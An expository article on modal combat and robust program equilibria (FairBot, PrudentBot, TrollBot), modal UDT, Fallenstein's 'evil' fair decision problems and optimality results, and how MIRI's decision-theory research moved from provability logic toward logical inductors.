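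Equilibria return if the agents themselves can randomize their moves, but this is trivial, because players can submit agents that ignore each other and play an equilibrium of the ordinary game. Mennen therefore asked whether every such game has an equilibrium that is also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another, and left the question open. In one variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the payoff for exploiting the other player is so high that both do best by randomizing who exploits whom, a Pareto-optimal equilibrium would need agents of unlimited rank.

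### Do different cooperative programs get along?

A player who can't choose the opponent's program would at least like to cooperate with other well-designed programs. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) tested four of them, including FairBot, a modified PrudentBot, and CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's.

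The fourth, the ε-grounded FairBot, uses simulation instead of searching for proofs. It cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. The random cooperation ensures that two such programs eventually stop simulating each other, but it also makes the program slightly exploitable. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a defector averages 1 + 2ε against it, which is no better than the 2 from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most one half.

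Every pair among the four cooperates and is an equilibrium. FairBot and the ε-grounded version cooperate, again by Löb's theorem. A proof that the grounded program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, and the grounded program would then cooperate too, because it either copies FairBot or cooperates anyway.

PrudentBot needed the modification because the grounded program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent's probability of defecting against DefectBot meets some threshold, and it works if that threshold is at most 1 − ε. CliqueBot is incompatible with all four. The result is good news for anyone submitting one of these four programs, but it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

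### Is FairBot the only program of its kind?

Another way to get a unique answer would be to list desirable properties and show that only one program has them. *Is there only one FairBot?* notes that several independently proposed rules turned out to be equivalent to FairBot's, and conjectures that FairBot is the only unexploitable modal agent of rank 0 that cooperates with itself.

A commenter, working with the language model Claude, found that this is true only for the simplest formulas. If no box appears inside another, every unexploitable rank-0 agent is equivalent to one of four:

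- ⊥, which never cooperates
- □⊥, which cooperates only if PA is inconsistent
- □X and ¬□⊥, where □X is short for FairBot's test
- □X, which is FairBot

Only the last cooperates with itself. The conjecture fails with two boxes. The counterexample is the program mentioned earlier that looks for a proof that a proof exists, which is why PrudentBot defects against it. The versions with three or more boxes are also counterexamples, as is a FairBot that searches in PA+1.

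PrudentBot has rank 1, so the conjecture would not have covered it anyway. Some people find its test against DefectBot arbitrary, because it concerns a different match from the one being played. They argue that the test should be whether the opponent would defect in the current match if it could prove that PrudentBot was going to defect. One proposed replacement tests roughly that, and its inventor expected it to cooperate with itself and FairBot and to defect against CooperateBot. But no modal agent of rank 0 can cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot.

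Another replacement, here called V, shows what one has to give up. It cooperates if PA+1 can prove that the opponent cooperates but PA cannot:

V(X) = ¬□X(V) and □(¬□⊥ → X(V))

V is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and scores 3 against CooperateBot, whose cooperation PA proves immediately. It scores only 1 against FairBot. If PA were inconsistent, V would find a PA proof that its opponent cooperates and would defect, so PA cannot prove that V cooperates. FairBot defects because it needs a proof that V cooperates.

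### The search for a standard

Barasz and colleagues ended their 2014 paper by asking whether modal agents have any natural definition of optimality that is neither trivial nor impossible to satisfy. In the 2026 interview with Filan, Oesterheld said that researchers still mostly prove that programs form Nash equilibria and treat robustness as an intuition. A game theorist who visited Oesterheld's conference poster found it strange that nobody had turned robustness into a formal solution concept. Filan would like to say that a decision procedure does well in all "fair" situations, but knows of no accepted definition of fairness. Oesterheld thinks most people agree that a fair situation should respond to what a player does, not to how the player is built, but doubts that this is enough. TrollBot supports that doubt because it responds only to provable behavior.

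Some recent work avoids the question by choosing a program after seeing the opponent's. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a language model the other players' source code and have it write a best reply, which it then revises using scores from play and tests of whether the code runs. The method solved several small coordination games and a grid-world task in which players gather food together. It doesn't help in modal combat, where a player has to submit a program before knowing whether it will face DefectBot or TrollBot.

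## How did MIRI use the result in its work on decision theory?

MIRI studied modal combat because it wanted a formal account of the right decision for an agent whose behavior others can predict. TrollBot played a small part in this work. It appears by name in the 2014 paper, LaVictoire's 2013 post and Arbital's article, but not in MIRI's research agenda or the later results described below. Those later results do concern the same question of whether any decision procedure can do best everywhere.

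### Newcomb's problem and source code

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a reliable predictor offers a player two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Whatever the second box contains, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking it alone, yet players who take only the second box leave with $1 million and those who take both leave with $1,000. Barasz and colleagues call the Prisoner's Dilemma with exchange of source code analogous to this problem. An opponent that reads a program's code corresponds to the predictor, and its cooperation corresponds to the $1 million.

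Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, judges an action only by what it causes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) applies it to a program playing an identical copy of itself. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating scores 2p on average and defecting scores 2p + 1, so the theory recommends defecting. Both copies then score 1, although they were certain to make the same move and could have scored 2 by cooperating. Cooperating also scores higher against an imperfect copy. If the opponent makes the same move 90% of the time, cooperating averages 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

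Evidential decision theory judges an action by what it is evidence for, so it recommends cooperating with a copy of the agent. But it also recommends paying a certain kind of blackmailer. Suppose an honest researcher can predict the agent and knows whether there is a scandal that will cost the agent $150 million. The researcher asks for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. Once the agent receives the request, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so it pays, even though paying cannot affect whether there is one.

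Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, was meant to avoid both mistakes. It chooses a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and evaluates that policy as if every copy of the algorithm followed it. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with another blackmailer, who can release a computer virus that will cost both sides $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The blackmailer releases it only if the agent will predictably pay. Paying is cheaper once the virus is out, but an agent with a policy of refusing never faces the virus.

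MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history of the modal combat paper, traces the paper to attempts to make such decision theories precise. In December 2011 Slepnev posted a formal model of UDT, developed with Vladimir Nesov. This inspired LaVictoire to try to formalize timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's, and that attempt became Masquerade. Slepnev found a fatal flaw in Masquerade, which LaVictoire repaired, and also insisted that optimality results were important. LaVictoire proposed a definition of optimality in September 2012 and noticed a month later that Masquerade didn't satisfy it. The search for an optimal program is therefore older than PrudentBot. LaVictoire described modal combat as a "toy universe" for studying advanced decision theory.

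### The research agenda

MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), lists decision theory as one of four topics in the design of highly reliable agents. Soares and Fallenstein argue that people should know what a good decision is before they trust a system to make decisions without oversight. The main difficulty is with what they call logical counterfactuals. A deterministic program takes only one action, so it is unclear what would have happened, especially to other programs that predict it or run the same algorithm, if it had taken a different action.

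Soares and Fallenstein give modal combat one paragraph in this discussion. They present it as a concrete model, with working code, in which some programs cooperate robustly without being exploitable, and they expect it to suggest new approaches to counterfactuals. They don't mention the obstacles to optimality. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* adds that UDT would need to recognize its own algorithm even when it is written differently, and that LaVictoire and colleagues had shown something vaguely similar to be possible in restricted settings.

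MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced LaVictoire's introduction to Löb's theorem, explains that the theorem illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

In 2013, LaVictoire concluded from the obstacles that modal agents were probably too restrictive a class for formalizing advanced decision theories. Fallenstein and others later kept the logic but replaced the opponent with a more general "universe", a program that produces an outcome and may refer to the agent's action.

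### Modal UDT

*A primer on provability logic* credits Slepnev with the proposal to restate UDT in provability logic. The resulting procedure, modal UDT, has a finite list of actions and a list of outcomes ranked from best to worst. It works as follows:

1. Start with the best outcome. For each action in turn, look for a PA proof that if this program takes the action, the outcome will follow.
2. Take the first action for which there is such a proof.
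3. If there is none, repeat the search with the next-best outcome.
4. If the search fails for every outcome, take the first action on the list.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the best imaginable outcome is $1,001,000, but neither action leads to it. PA proves that taking one box leads to $1 million, so modal UDT takes one box.

An "if–then" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a proof of one could mislead this search. If PA proved that the program will not take both boxes, it would also prove that taking both leads to $1,001,000. Modal UDT would act on that second proof and take both boxes, making the first statement false. Since PA proves only true statements, it cannot prove that the program will not take both boxes.

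The protection disappears when the search is about another program. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always answers "Low", where the payoffs are 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". PA proves that the program doesn't answer "Med", so it also proves that if the program did answer "Med", the payoff would be 3. The search can therefore report "Med" as the program's best choice.

### "Evil" decision problems

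A LessWrong user called drnickbone had argued informally that every decision theory fails on some fair problem where a simple alternative succeeds. In late 2014 Fallenstein turned this into a theorem about modal decision theories, which are procedures that, like modal UDT, can refer to the universe only inside boxes. A problem P is fair if the outcome depends only on the action taken, and provably fair if PA can prove this:

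(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

So two agents that take the same action get the same outcome, however they chose it.

For any modal decision theory T with at least two actions, the construction of its "evil" problem is short.

1. Let F(a, b) be the universe that gives the best outcome if actions a and b differ, and the second-best outcome if they are the same.
2. Find the action B that satisfies B = T(F(B, B)). The general theorem about boxed equations guarantees that there is one. Since B never differs from itself, B is just what T does when the second-best outcome is certain.
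3. Let the evil problem be P(a) = F(a, B). It compares the player's action with B, which is now a fixed sentence.
4. T's own action in P has to satisfy the equation that defines B. All solutions are provably equivalent, so T takes action B and gets the second-best outcome.
5. Any agent that takes a different action gets the best outcome.

The problem is provably fair because the player's action appears in it only outside boxes. If T takes action 1 in this problem, even a program that always takes action 2 does better.

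TrollBot isn't fair in this sense, because its move depends on what a program would do in a different match. UnfairBot and PrudentBot, for example, both defect against TrollBot but get different scores. The outcome of an evil problem doesn't depend on the player's behavior elsewhere, so requiring fairness would exclude TrollBot but not evil problems. TrollBot is a more general obstacle, though, because no program can get the best possible score against both it and DefectBot, while each theory needs its own evil problem.

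One commenter replied that a rival can beat UDT in this way only by computing for longer, because it has to work out what UDT will do and then do something else. If UDT were given the rival's action in advance, it could do equally well. This argument doesn't quite fit a rival that always takes action 2, since that program computes nothing. But whoever chose that rival for this problem had to know what T does, so the advantage still comes from information that T lacks.

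Fallenstein later defended the losing theory with a different argument. An evil problem looks bad for T if one imagines replacing T with another agent. But if T itself had acted differently, B would have been different too, and T would still have received the second-best outcome.

### Optimality with extra axioms

Fallenstein also proved that for every provably fair problem, one can add finitely many true axioms to PA so that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent. This adapted an earlier result about UDT with limited proof length by Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran.

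1. In a fair problem, each action leads to one definite outcome, whichever agent takes it. Add axioms that state which outcome follows from which action. The list is finite because there are finitely many actions.
2. Let i be an action with the best available outcome. The new axioms, together with the fairness of the problem, prove that if modal UDT takes i, it gets this outcome. The search therefore stops at this proof or earlier.
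3. Suppose it stopped at a proof that some action leads to a better outcome. Modal UDT would take that action. The proof uses only true axioms, so modal UDT would really get a better outcome than any agent can, which is impossible.

This version of the theorem nearly gives the agent the answer, since the added axioms are a complete table of actions and outcomes. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, also by Fallenstein, proves a stronger version that a commenter named Paul had suggested. In that version, modal UDT does at least as well as any given rival if it can prove from its axioms what the rival does in the problem and what outcome the rival gets. The stronger theorem makes precise the reply that the rival's advantage is only information.

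Fallenstein and Herreshoff then found that the axioms need only include a strong enough statement of consistency, and don't have to mention the problem. This is because every sentence built only from ⊥, boxes and connectives can be proved or refuted in PA+n for some n. Modal UDT can therefore search for proofs in PA+n, with n large enough for the problem.

On its own evil problem with two actions, modal UDT using PA takes action 1 and gets the second-best outcome. Computed level by level, its action is 1 at level 0, 2 at level 1, and 1 from level 2 on. PA cannot prove that it takes action 1, but PA+2 can. A version that searches for proofs in PA+2 therefore proves that action 2 leads to the best outcome, and takes it. But this stronger version has its own evil problem, which requires a still stronger system, so no single PA+n works for every problem.

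### Agents whose actions are predicted by proof

The optimality theorem covers universes that run the agent and respond to what it does. Modal agents respond to what PA can prove about the other player, and the theorem fails in this case. LaVictoire showed this in a post from March 2015 or earlier, using an example he worked out with Herreshoff. Fallenstein discusses the post in *On notation for modal UDT*, mainly to object to its loose notation.

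The example has two universes, each with a good and a bad outcome. The agent either takes action a or doesn't.

- Universe 1 gives the good outcome exactly when PA proves that the agent takes a.
- Universe 2 gives the good outcome exactly when PA proves that the agent does not take a.

An agent that always takes action a succeeds in universe 1, and an agent that never takes it succeeds in universe 2. No modal decision theory succeeds in both. For a theory T, let A₁ be the statement that T takes a in universe 1, and A₂ the statement that T takes a in universe 2.

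1. T can refer to the universe only inside boxes, so, like a modal agent, it would act the same way everywhere if PA were inconsistent. PA can prove this: □⊥ → (A₁ ↔ A₂).
2. Suppose T gets the good outcome in both universes. Then PA proves A₁ and also proves ¬A₂, so it proves that the two actions differ.
3. By line 1, PA then also proves ¬□⊥, its own consistency, which it cannot do. So T fails in at least one of the universes.

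Giving T stronger axioms doesn't help. A theory that searches for proofs in PA+n still refers to the universe only inside boxes, so line 1 still holds.

LaVictoire noted that the example is also an obstacle to optimality in modal combat. If a means cooperating, the two universes use the same tests as FairBot and UnfairBot, and no modal agent can get both of those bots to cooperate. Both universes test the agent's action in the current problem, while TrollBot tests its move in another match. Excluding TrollBot for that reason would therefore not remove this obstacle.

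Modal UDT can also lose in a single universe of this kind. In one of Fallenstein's examples, action 2 always gives the middle of three outcomes. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent won't take action 1, in which case it gives the worst. A program that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome, but modal UDT takes action 2. This is because PA proves that modal UDT would take action 1 only if PA were inconsistent. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that modal UDT doesn't take action 1, so the outcome would be the worst. PA therefore proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome for modal UDT. Modal UDT avoids action 1 because of this statement, which is true only because modal UDT never takes that action.

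Moving to a stronger system with each successive proof search does not fully fix this. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that a constant agent can still outperform this "escalating" version when the environment predicts the agent by proof. LaVictoire was unhappy even with the name "modal UDT", because the procedure fails at things that UDT is intuitively supposed to do.

### The turn to logical inductors

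Arbital's article on modal combat leaves open the question of how to define optimality well. A commenter on the article was more pessimistic, writing that the evidence "points away from there being any deeply useful form of optimality". Copies of the page don't include the commenter's name or the date. The commenter was evidently close to MIRI, since the comment describes the institute's research direction at the time. The comment must date from 2016 or later because it mentions logical inductors.

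A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns and keeps revising probabilities for logical statements, including ones that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced the idea in 2016. They treated the probabilities as prices for bets on the statements. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

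The commenter found provability logic more restrictive than logical inductors and had moved most of their thinking about decision theory to the latter. Modal combat was still useful for illustrating a few basic concepts, but was no longer essential to MIRI's research. LaVictoire had suggested a move in this direction in 2013, when he listed using probabilistic information instead of certainty among the next extensions. A modal agent learns only whether a proof exists, so if PA proves neither of two statements, it cannot distinguish one that is probably true from one that is probably false, whereas a logical inductor can give them different probabilities.
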